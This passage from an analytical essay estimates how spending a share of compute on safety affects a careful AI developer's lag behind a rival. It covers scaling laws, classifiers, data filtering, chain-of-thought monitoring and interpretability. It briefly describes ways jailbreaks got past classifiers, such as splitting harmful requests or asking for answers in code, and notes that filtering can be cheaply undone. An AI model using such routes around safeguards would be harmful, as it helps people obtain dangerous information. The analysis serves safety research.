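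These effects would be hard to see in practice. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A shortfall of 10% or even 18% is tiny compared with that uncertainty. Longer tasks added to the uncertainty because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite had times measured on people, while the others had estimates.

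### Game ratings and win rates

The same game results can show a shrinking, constant or growing gap, depending on how capability is measured. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and a player's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. The Elo rating used in chess is the logarithm of that strength. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so strength rose as a power of compute.

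Suppose, for illustration, that strength is proportional to compute. The table compares the two developers with each other and with a fixed opponent of strength 1, such as a human champion.

| Rival's strength | Careful developer's strength | Gap in strength | Gap in Elo points | Rival's wins against fixed opponent | Careful developer's wins against fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 39 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
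| 10 | 8 | 2 | 39 | 90.9% | 88.9% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 39 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 39 | 99.90% | 99.88% |

The safety share soon hardly matters if capability is measured by games against the human chess champion. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so better chess engines don't change the result. But when the two developers' systems play each other, the careful developer's system wins 44.4% of games in every row of the table. That rate may not stay constant in games with a perfect strategy, because returns diminish as both players approach it.

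### Developers whose compute grows at different rates

Fogelson and colleagues classify measures by what happens between a leader and a developer whose compute grows more slowly. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two eventually disappears, whatever their growth rates, and "mighty" if it does not. Formally, P is meek if it never falls as compute rises and

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows,

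for every starting compute C₀ and every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1.

Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' scores keep rising towards the same limit, so the difference between them shrinks towards zero. To illustrate, the group started from the release of GPT-4 and projected forward METR's older estimate that time horizons double every seven months, with the slower developer following the same path at about 55% of the leader's speed. After five years, the leader succeeds at one-hour tasks about 26 percentage points more often. After ten years, that difference is under 3 points, but the gap in time horizon has grown from 35 hours to more than 14,000.

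For measures without a bound, the theorem's dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A measure that grows more slowly than this is meek; any other is mighty. The theorem assumes that the measure's growth is smooth enough to rule out endless speeding up and slowing down. After t years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are roughly t × ln b and t × ln a. Their ratio approaches ln b / ln a, and taking another logarithm turns this into a constant difference. With yearly growth of 14-fold (b) and 3.9-fold (a), the gap in log log C approaches about 0.66.

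With a constant safety share, the careful developer's compute grows as fast as its rival's. The dividing line between capability measures that make the gap shrink and those that make it grow is therefore much higher, at log C.

| How the measure grows with compute | Leader against slower-growing developer | Rival against careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Vanishes | Vanishes |
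| As log log C | Settles at a constant | Vanishes |
| As the square root of log C | Grows | Vanishes |
| As log C | Grows | Constant |
| As a power of C | Grows | Grows |

Every measure that is meek in Fogelson and colleagues' sense also lets the careful developer catch up, but some measures that let it catch up are not meek. On a capability index that rises with log C, a developer with a flat budget falls further behind each year, while one that gives up a steady fifth of its compute stays 1.6 points behind. So showing that a measure is mighty does not show that a constant safety share makes the gap grow.

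### A 20% penalty on five measures

The next table shows the effect of the same 20% safety share on five measures, at the start and again after effective compute has grown a hundredfold, which takes about 21 months at 14-fold yearly growth. The rival starts with a task horizon of 40 hours and the loss of a model trained on 10^25 FLOP.

| Measure | Gap at the start | Gap after hundredfold growth |
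|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| Success rate on 40-hour tasks | 2.2 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Capability index | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Games won against the rival | 44% to 56% | 44% to 56% |
| Task horizon | 3.9 hours | 31 hours |

The rows come from separate sources and don't describe one real model. The exponents for the index and for games are illustrative, as is the 0.454 for the horizon when applied to frontier models. The success rates also depend on the assumption, which Fogelson and colleagues make too, that a model's 50% horizon is five times as long as its 80% horizon. The careful developer is 31 days behind in every row.

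### Which measure matters

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle how large a gap in AI capability is. Measuring the gap would require a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores, index points and hours of human work are all related to capability, but equal increases on any of them may reflect unequal improvements. If Lewis is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the gap is growing without first choosing units.

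The objection is much less damaging to the time lag. If we replace a measure with its square, its logarithm or any other quantity that rises whenever the measure does, the size of the gap changes, but the date on which the careful developer reaches its rival's present level does not. The compute-equivalent penalty doesn't change either. A lag of 31 days is therefore a firmer result than a gap of 1.6 points or 3.9 hours, though it doesn't show how much those 31 days matter.

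Fogelson and colleagues think the right measure depends on what a user values. They imagine two software engineers who work with AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in between, so a better model can help only until the success rate is perfect. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and keeps gaining as models improve. With the careful developer's model, the first engineer would lose less and less over time, while the second would lose more and more hours.

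Gundlach and colleagues defend loss as a measure of capability. They suspect that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, but they allow for important exceptions. For instance, a model that lacks the rules of arithmetic could have only slightly higher loss, because little ordinary text depends on arithmetic. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that human text does not contain.

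High scores on general measures do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard expected of an employee. For an employer who accepts only work of that standard, a gap of 1.6 points makes no difference while both models fall short. Once the rival's model meets that standard, the employer can use it immediately or wait about a month for the careful developer's. Some dangerous capabilities have a similar threshold. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, where most of the harm may come from the model being able to do this at all.

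In some contests only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the careful developer can lose every time, even on a benchmark where the gap is shrinking towards zero. It loses less often if chance affects the results. With the 44.4% win rate from the game example, it would win nearly half of all contracts if each depended on a single trial. But if the buyer ran 101 independent trials and chose the model that won more of them, the careful developer would get the contract only about 13% of the time. A small, constant disadvantage is therefore more likely to decide the contract when testing is more thorough.

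Release dates matter too, because developers improve their public models in jumps. Suppose each developer releases a new model every four months, and the careful developer's releases fall at a random point in its rival's cycle. Its new model takes the lead only if it arrives more than 31 days (the length of its lag) after the rival's last one, and it keeps the lead until the rival's next release. On average, the careful developer would have the best public model 28% of the time, compared with 50% if it spent nothing on safety. If both released every two months, it would have the best model 12% of the time. These percentages stay the same as long as the lag and the release schedule do, even if the gap in loss, points or hours changes.

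## Whether safety work costs a constant share of compute

The careful developer stays 31 days behind only if safety work takes the same 20% of its compute in every generation of models. Some safety work uses about the same amount of compute whatever the model's size, so its share shrinks as models grow. Other measures could use more compute on larger models, or reduce what a developer gains from each increase in compute.

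### Five forms a cost can take

In the mildest case, safety work takes a fixed amount of compute per model, whatever the model's size. If that amount is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it is 20% of a budget of 10^25 FLOP but only 0.2% of a budget of 10^27 FLOP. The lag then falls from 31 days at the smaller budget to about 7 hours at the larger one, whereas a constant 20% share would keep it at 31 days.

A safety measure could also lower the scaling exponent. Suppose that α falls from 0.155 to 0.150 and that the two developers' curves meet at 10^21 FLOP. If the rival trains with C, the careful developer reaches the same loss with C′, where

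(C′/10^21)^0.150 = (C/10^21)^0.155.

Solving for the ratio gives C′/C = (C/10^21)^(1/30). The careful developer therefore needs 1.36 times its rival's compute at 10^25 FLOP, 1.58 times at 10^27 and 1.85 times at 10^29. It makes about 97% as much progress as its rival in any period, so it falls another 12 days behind every year, however fast compute grows.

Someone who tracked only loss would miss the growing lag, because the difference in loss peaks at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and then shrinks. Between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, it falls from 0.0067 to 0.0033 while the lag doubles. The change in the exponent would also be hard to detect, because refitting the Chinchilla data moved α by 0.023, more than four times the change assumed here.

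A higher loss floor is worse in the long run. The data filter from the earlier example adds 0.0050 to the loss at every scale, so the careful developer needs more and more compute to match its rival.

| Rival's compute (FLOP) | Compute the careful developer needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.3 times as much |
| 10^27 | 1.6 times |
| 10^29 | 2.8 times |
| 10^31 | 10 times |
| 10^33 | 430 times |
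| Above 2.5 × 10^34 | No amount is enough |

The rival's loss reaches the careful developer's floor at about 2.5 × 10^34 FLOP. Budgets that large are a long way off, and at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP the effect of a higher floor would be easy to mistake for the effect of spending a constant share of compute on safety.

The last form is a delay before release, for example to test a finished model. A delay uses little compute, but it can put the developer far behind when the field moves fast. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, releasing three months late is equivalent to losing 48% of effective compute. At 1.4-fold growth, the same delay is equivalent to losing 8%. The delay stays constant if the developer works on its next model during the tests. If that work has to wait for the results, the developer could lose the same amount of time again with each generation.

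The next table compares the five forms by their compute-equivalent penalty and their lag at 14-fold yearly growth.

| Form of cost | Penalty at 10^25 FLOP | At 10^27 | At 10^29 | Lag at 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 20% | 0.2% | 0.002% | 4 minutes |
| Constant share of 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31 days |
| Exponent of 0.150 instead of 0.155 | 26% | 36% | 45% | 82 days |
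| Floor higher by 0.0050 | 20% | 36% | 59% | 4 months |
| Release 31 days late | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31 days |

### Training, research and serving customers

Safety work during training leaves less compute for the model or makes that compute less effective. Safety work during research takes chips from experiments that might have produced better algorithms. Safety work while serving customers doesn't weaken the model, but it uses more compute as the number of customers grows, and the developer must either raise its prices or take the chips from other work.

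Leike divides alignment taxes differently, by whether the developer loses performance, development effort or time. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes measuring lost performance by the extra inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer requests) that the safer model needs to perform as well as the unaligned one. If the safer model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but the correct figure is 30%, because the unaligned model would have written one of the four answers anyway.

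The compute-equivalent penalty from such a tax depends on how much compute the developer spends on serving customers. If it spends as much on serving customers as on capability work, and takes any extra chips from capability work, a 30% tax removes 30% of its capability compute and puts it 49 days behind. If it spends twice as much on serving customers, the same tax removes 60%.

Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of that work did not depend on the model's size, so the same effort on a model ten times as expensive would cost 0.5% to 2% as much as the model. But he added that a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. Alignment spending could therefore stay fixed as budgets grow, but it may rise with them because developers choose to do more.

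Alignment training also became faster. It took about nine months for GPT-3, but by late 2022, when Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. Only part of this time adds to a developer's lag behind a rival that ignores safety, since the rival would still have to turn a raw text predictor into a product.

Leike also considered a future in which AI systems do the alignment research. If each new model needs a fixed amount of this work, worth 1% of the model's development cost, even a 1,000% tax on the AI researchers would raise the total to only 11%. He thought a heavy tax might be tolerable for these systems because they don't have to compete for customers. But he warned that the taxes could compound if each generation had a higher performance tax than the last. If researchers instead found one method that worked at every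 scale, it would have a fixed, one-time cost.

### Classifiers that check inputs and outputs

Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented case of a safety measure that adds to the compute needed to run a model. These smaller models check conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons. They defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased inference compute by 23.7%. The classifiers also raised the share of requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though Anthropic's announcement of the system says this increase was not statistically significant.

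A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that used much less compute than the old one. The old system judged prompts and answers separately, so attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model answer in code. The researchers first built a classifier that read each answer together with its prompt. It caught more of these attacks but used 50% more compute than the old system.

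The group then reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for the second stage. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 FLOP per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOP.

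The extra compute fell to 3.5% of what the old system had needed, which works out to a drop from 23.7% to about 0.8%. This is in line with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Protection also improved. In about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 tries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. No tester found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

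The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. But they themselves measured a rate of 0.073% for the old type of system on real traffic, and two of their intermediate versions refused less often than the final one.

The probe's share of compute should keep falling as models grow, because it does one multiplication per internal signal, while the main model has thousands of parameters per signal. The larger classifier also doesn't have to grow in step with the model it protects. But attackers adapt, and expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate versions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. If better attacks require larger classifiers, the share of compute spent on safety could rise again.

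### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing text about it before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text related to biological threats. More than nine-tenths of the documents passed a keyword search, and a small language model examined the rest, using about 0.83% as much compute as training. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the group observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

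The filter's share of compute should fall with scale, because filtering takes a fixed amount of compute per token, while training takes more per token as the number of parameters rises. The same filter would take only about 0.08% of the compute for a model ten times as large. This assumes that the same small classifier remains good enough, which may not be true. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Since larger models train on more text, the filter would have to let through a smaller fraction of the harmful documents as models grow.

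Shilov and colleagues tested a method that tolerates mistakes in labelling. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving a small part of it for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only that part, which they deleted after training. The model's loss on other subjects was then slightly higher than that of an ordinary model. They report this difference as a compute penalty of 5% in one part of the paper and 6% in another.

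They did not measure this penalty at several model sizes, so we can't tell whether it is a constant share. In a separate experiment, they removed Spanish from models trained on stories in English and Spanish. Even unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part of the model. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones absorbed less of the unwanted knowledge outside the reserved part. This suggests the method works better at larger scale, but it is little evidence about how the penalty changes. The method also lets a developer get two versions of a model from a single training run, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for the public.

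Rathi and Radford (2026) measured a lower scaling exponent in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. With both methods, the compute gap grew with model size.

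Outside medicine, scores dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities. Stricter filters lowered scores more in every subject. A developer that has filtered out only dangerous knowledge wants the growing gap, but a vaccine researcher might need some of that knowledge. For that customer, the filtered model would fall further behind its unfiltered rival each year, even if the two were almost equal on general benchmarks.

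*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences. Filtering out viral proteins hurt larger models more on tasks about viruses, and restoring the lost ability also cost more in larger models. Even so, the paper estimates that undoing the filtering of a language model would cost less than $100. A developer that publishes its model's parameters may therefore need further safeguards, which would add to its costs.

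The next table converts these overheads into penalties and lags where the source gives enough data. For the classifiers, it assumes that the developer splits its compute equally between serving customers and improving capability, and takes the extra compute from the capability half.

| Measure | Where the cost falls | Compute-equivalent penalty | Lag at 14-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, 2025 | Serving customers | 24% | 37 days |
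| Classifiers, 2026 | Serving customers | 1% | 1 day |
| Document filter | Training | 0.8% | 1 day |
| Reserved parameters | Training | 5–6% | 7–9 days |
| Word-level filter, on medical text only | Training | Over 99.9% | 3.4 years |

The classifier figures come from a commercial system, but the others come from models much smaller than today's best. The low penalties also depend on the measures being narrow. Each covers a few dangerous subjects, and none would stop a model from pursuing its own goals.

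### Readable reasoning and interpretable architectures

Other safety measures help people see what a model is doing, and these may take more compute. A second model can check a reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined how well such checks work on models of different sizes. The company trained a family of models, the largest with 100 times the training compute of the smallest, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor.

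The smaller model needs more inference compute to match the larger one's ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. If the developer instead used that extra compute to let the larger model think longer, performance would be slightly better but the reasoning would be harder to monitor. OpenAI gives no single figure for the tax, and it trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the comparison. Customers may also have to wait longer for an answer. The tax could rise with scale if developers keep giving up larger and larger models to keep the reasoning readable, but a smaller model also takes less compute to train, which offsets some of the tax.

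Changing the model's architecture takes even more compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which nearly all parameters were zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the most extreme case. Each unit has only a few connections, so researchers can trace how the model performs a task. On 20 simple programming tasks, the part of the model responsible was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. One such part, which selected a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, had only 12 units and 9 connections.

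The group describes these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and thinks they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still described the method as needing substantially more compute than ordinary training. If an interpretable model needed, say, ten times the compute of an ordinary one, the penalty would be 90% and the lag ten and a half months. That lag would stay constant if the factor of ten did.

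Safety work might not take a constant share of compute. Gao and colleagues found that larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, which could reduce that share over time. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, so nobody knows whether the trend continues at the size of commercial models. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with links that translate between the two. If this works for large models, a developer could sell the ordinary model and use the sparse one to study it. The developer would then spend the extra compute on research instead of on every model it trains and serves.

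### Which part of the tax persists with scale

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) offers a theory of which capability losses from safety training should disappear as models grow. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training pushes the model along the safety direction, which also changes every capability except those at right angles to it.

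Young's tax rate measures the overlap. For a single capability it is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 when the directions coincide. If the total change to the model is limited, the share of the possible safety gain that is available without any change in capability is

√(1 − tax rate).

With a tax rate of 0.25, a developer can get 87% of the maximum gain for free.

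Some of the overlap is accidental. A model represents more concepts than its space has dimensions, so unrelated concepts cannot all be at right angles. If m capabilities have no real connection to safety and the space has d dimensions, then

tax rate ≈ persistent part + m/d.

With 200 such capabilities, the accidental part is 5% in a space of 4,000 dimensions and 1.25% in a space of 16,000. It shrinks towards zero as models get wider, unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast.

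The part of the tax that persists comes from tasks whose knowledge or skills can serve both good and bad ends. A model has to anticipate what a reader believes and feels both to write persuasively and to manipulate people. Much of the chemistry that helps a student could also help a poisoner. Young predicts that as models grow, the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off above zero, while the tax on arithmetic and translation will fade.

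Young has not tested these predictions. The theory covers small changes to a model and its average behaviour, whereas safeguards against determined attackers will probably carry a larger penalty. Some results fit the theory, but Young acknowledges that they would fit many others too. For example, Niu and colleagues designed a safety training method to avoid disturbing other abilities, and it lowered scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks but by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement on models of several sizes to find out whether such a loss is accidental or persistent.

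Also, the tax rate measures overlap, not compute. A persistent overlap could appear as a constant share of compute, a higher floor or a lower exponent on the affected tasks, and the theory does not predict which. The developer's lag would stay constant in the first case and grow in the other two.

### When alignment training improves performance

The tax can also be negative. In an example from Leike's post, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and needed roughly 135 times as much compute per token. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. A model can therefore score lower on benchmarks while becoming more useful to customers.

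*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, argues that negative alignment taxes could become common. It quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. That would fit Young's idea that some of the tax fades with scale. Young's theory also allows for a negative tax, which occurs when improving a model's capability also makes it safer.

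Commenters on the post objected that this treats two kinds of training as one. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but training it to refuse dangerous requests probably doesn't, and a developer that wanted only usefulness could leave out the refusals. One commenter added that the comparison should include other uses of the money, because a developer that knows a cheaper way to improve its model still pays a tax when it chooses the safety method. The authors replied that some safety methods might turn out to be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities.

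Even if they are right, negative taxes may do little to improve the careful developer's position. A rival that cares only about profit will adopt any safety method that improves its model, as the major developers all did with the kind of training behind InstructGPT. The method then benefits both developers and doesn't change the gap between them. The careful developer alone does the safety work that its rival considers unprofitable, and the average tax on that work can be positive even if the average over all safety work is negative.

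### What laboratories promise and spend

OpenAI made its 20% pledge in July 2023 for four years of work by a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

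Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety work would have received a fixed amount of compute, because the promise covered only compute secured by 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of its 2023 compute is less than 1% of its 2026 compute.

Anthropic's estimate of about 6% for one week of 2026 is hard to compare with the pledge because it covers only research compute. If research took half of a company's compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. The figure also depends on what counts as safety. The training that made InstructGPT more helpful and less harmful could count as safety work, product development or some of each, and Leike guessed that this training alone cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3.

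Under the assumptions used above, the current classifiers and the document filter would together take about 2% of capability compute, so most of a 20% share would have to go to research or to safeguards that use more compute. A developer can keep that share constant if it chooses, because no scaling law determines how much safety research it does.

New risks might push the share of compute a developer needs for safety from 6% up to 20%. At 14-fold yearly growth, the lag would rise from 9 days to 31 and then stop rising. Doubling the lag from there would require a share of 36%, and doubling it once more would require 59%. The lag can keep growing only if the developer eventually uses nearly all of its compute for safety.

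## When the compute given up would have improved the algorithms

The 31-day lag depends on the assumption, which Fogelson and colleagues also make, that better algorithms reach every developer at the same time. But companies find many of their improvements by running experiments, which use compute. If a safety share of 20% also leaves the careful developer with a fifth less compute for experiments, its algorithms will improve more slowly, and it will end up with less than 80% of its rival's effective compute.

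### How much compute goes to experiments

Companies rarely publish how they divide their research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, trial runs and unreleased models.

AI systems that help with the research now also use some of this compute. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of the model of that name, reported that the share of research compute spent on running coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was therefore at most 1% before the increase. OpenAI added that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

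### A research equation

Let A be a developer's algorithmic efficiency, meaning how many times less compute it needs to reach a given loss than it would with the methods of some starting year. Its effective compute is then A × C. A simple equation for how A improves is

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β.

Here E is the compute spent on experiments and θ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ, which Gan assumes is one half, is the elasticity of the pace with respect to experiment compute. The exponent β reflects how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

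If research input E grows at a steady rate, efficiency A eventually does too. When A^β grows faster than E^λ, the growth rate of A falls. That rate can stay constant only if A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, which means that A grows in proportion to E^(λ/β). The exponent r = λ/β is the percentage by which efficiency rises in the long run when research input rises by 1%.

If the careful developer takes its safety share equally from training and experiments, it has (1 − s) times its rival's experiment compute, so its algorithms end up (1 − s)^r times as efficient. Its training runs are also (1 − s) times as large. Multiplying the two gives

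careful developer's effective compute / rival's effective compute = (1 − s)^(1 + r).

| Safety share | r = 0 (shared algorithms) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 83% |
| 20% | 80% | 72% | 64% | 51% |
| One third | 67% | 54% | 44% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 13% |

With a safety share of 20% and r at 1, the careful developer has 64% of its rival's effective compute, a compute-equivalent penalty of 36%. Its reducible loss is 7.2% higher than its rival's and its task horizon is 18% shorter, compared with 3.5% and 10% when both have the same algorithms. The ratio of their effective compute is still fixed, because the formula contains neither the date nor the amount of compute.

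The lag grows less than the penalty does. If the compute of both developers grows 5-fold a year, the careful developer's training runs and experiments are now as large as its rival's were 51 days ago. It therefore repeats its rival's history, including the same discoveries, 51 days later. The value of r doesn't change this lag, because a higher r increases the careful developer's shortfall and the speed of progress in the same proportion. The result also doesn't depend on loss following a power law.

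This larger lag takes time to develop. Suppose λ is one half and efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the rate included in the 14-fold annual growth used earlier. The careful developer starts its safety work with the same algorithms as its rival, so at first it has 80% of its rival's effective compute and is 31 days behind. After one year it has 74% and is 42 days behind, and after three years it has 70% and is 49 days behind. It eventually settles at 69% and 51 days. Someone who saw only the first year could easily conclude, wrongly, that the gap would keep growing.

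In the equation, all progress also comes from compute. In practice, researchers' ideas matter too, and the two developers have equally able staff. If these ideas would have come without the extra experiments, the lag settles between 31 and 51 days.

### When models do the research

So far, a better algorithm has only made the next improvement harder to find. If AI systems do the research, it also helps, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers or better ones. Suppose that the research input is no longer E but A × E. The equation becomes

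growth rate of A = θ × (A × E)^λ / A^β = θ × E^λ × A^(λ − β).

Whether research now speeds itself up depends on whether λ or β is larger. If r is below 1, β is larger, and the growing difficulty of research outweighs the speedup from earlier progress. The gap is still fixed, but it can be very large, because the careful developer has only (1 − s)^(1/(1 − r)) of its rival's effective compute. With a safety share of 20%, that is 64% if r is 0.5, 33% if r is 0.8 and 11% if r is 0.9. The lag is still 51 days, because the careful developer still repeats its rival's history.

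If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research more than it makes further research harder, and no ratio between the developers is stable. The next table compares the two cases. Neither developer adds chips in either case, to separate this effect from hardware growth. The rival's efficiency initially improves 2.8-fold a year, and λ is one half.

| Years of automated research | Careful developer's efficiency relative to its rival's, r = 0.8 | The same, r = 1.2 |
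|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 65% |
| 6 | 69% | 28% |
| 9 | 63% | 2.5% |
| Later | Settles at 41% | Keeps falling |

At r = 1.2, the careful developer takes 12% longer than its rival to reach any given level of efficiency. It reaches the rival's three-year level about four months late and the nine-year level more than a year late. This is the first case in which a constant safety share makes both the ratio and the lag grow, even though everything the developer gives up is a constant share of its compute.

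The growth cannot last forever. With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency in less than 12 years, which is impossible because every algorithm needs some computation to learn. Once both developers get close to the best possible algorithms, the gap between their algorithms closes, and only the 20% difference in compute remains. By then the rival may have had a very large lead for years.

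The threshold of 1 also depends on better algorithms helping research as much as more chips do. They may help less, because an AI researcher with an excellent idea still has to wait for the experiment to finish. If better algorithms speed up research only half as much as more chips do, r has to exceed 2 before the gap starts to grow.

### How large r is

Recent growth rates give a rough estimate of r, because on the steady path the logarithm of efficiency grows r times as fast as the logarithm of experiment compute. If experiment compute has grown 5-fold a year, as training compute did, and efficiency 2.8-fold, then r is ln 2.8 / ln 5, or 0.64. Redwood Research's higher figure for algorithmic progress, 4.5-fold a year, gives 0.93. Both estimates are too high if the companies' growing research staff produced part of the efficiency gain.

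Published estimates vary much more. Epoch AI's researchers put r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good public records of its development. For AI research as a whole, the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a middle value of 1.2. With a safety share of 20%, the careful developer would have 73% of its rival's effective compute at the bottom of that range and 36% at the top, before counting any research by AI systems. The range also extends well to either side of 1, so we can't tell from it whether automated research would make the gap grow.

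These estimates combine people and compute into one research input, but the careful developer gives up only compute. If compute accounts for half of the input, a 1% cut in compute lowers efficiency by about r/2% instead of r%. At Forethought's middle value of r, the exponent would then be 1 + r/2, or 1.6, instead of 1 + r, or 2.2.

The way companies divide their compute is also evidence about r. To get as much effective compute as possible in the long run, a developer would spend r times as much of its capability compute on experiments as on training runs. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI suggests that more than half goes to experiments, which would be consistent with an r above 1. This evidence is weak because OpenAI may have misjudged the split, and some of the compute counted as research went to unreleased models, not to better algorithms.

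### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

A developer with less compute may also gain less from the same algorithm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and innovations they had not tested added less than another 10-fold.

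The group then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at several sizes. Loss fell faster with compute for transformers, so their advantage increased with scale. Including this effect, the group could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Small models had therefore improved by much less than the headline figure.

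Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, might save a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the saving follows a power law between those two points, a developer with 20% less compute gets 2.5% less benefit from the method, so its total penalty rises from 20% to 22%.

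In the extreme case, the entire 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms would come from using known methods at larger scale. The lag would then be 51 days even if the two developers shared every idea, because each one's progress would depend entirely on its own compute.

Scale-dependent algorithms also make r harder to estimate. If researchers compare this year's methods with much older ones at the scale of this year's models, some of the improvement they find would not have happened without the growth in compute since the older methods were introduced. Counting all of it as algorithmic progress makes r look too high. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra hardware, but expects the effect to be small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months,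 and compute grows little in that time.
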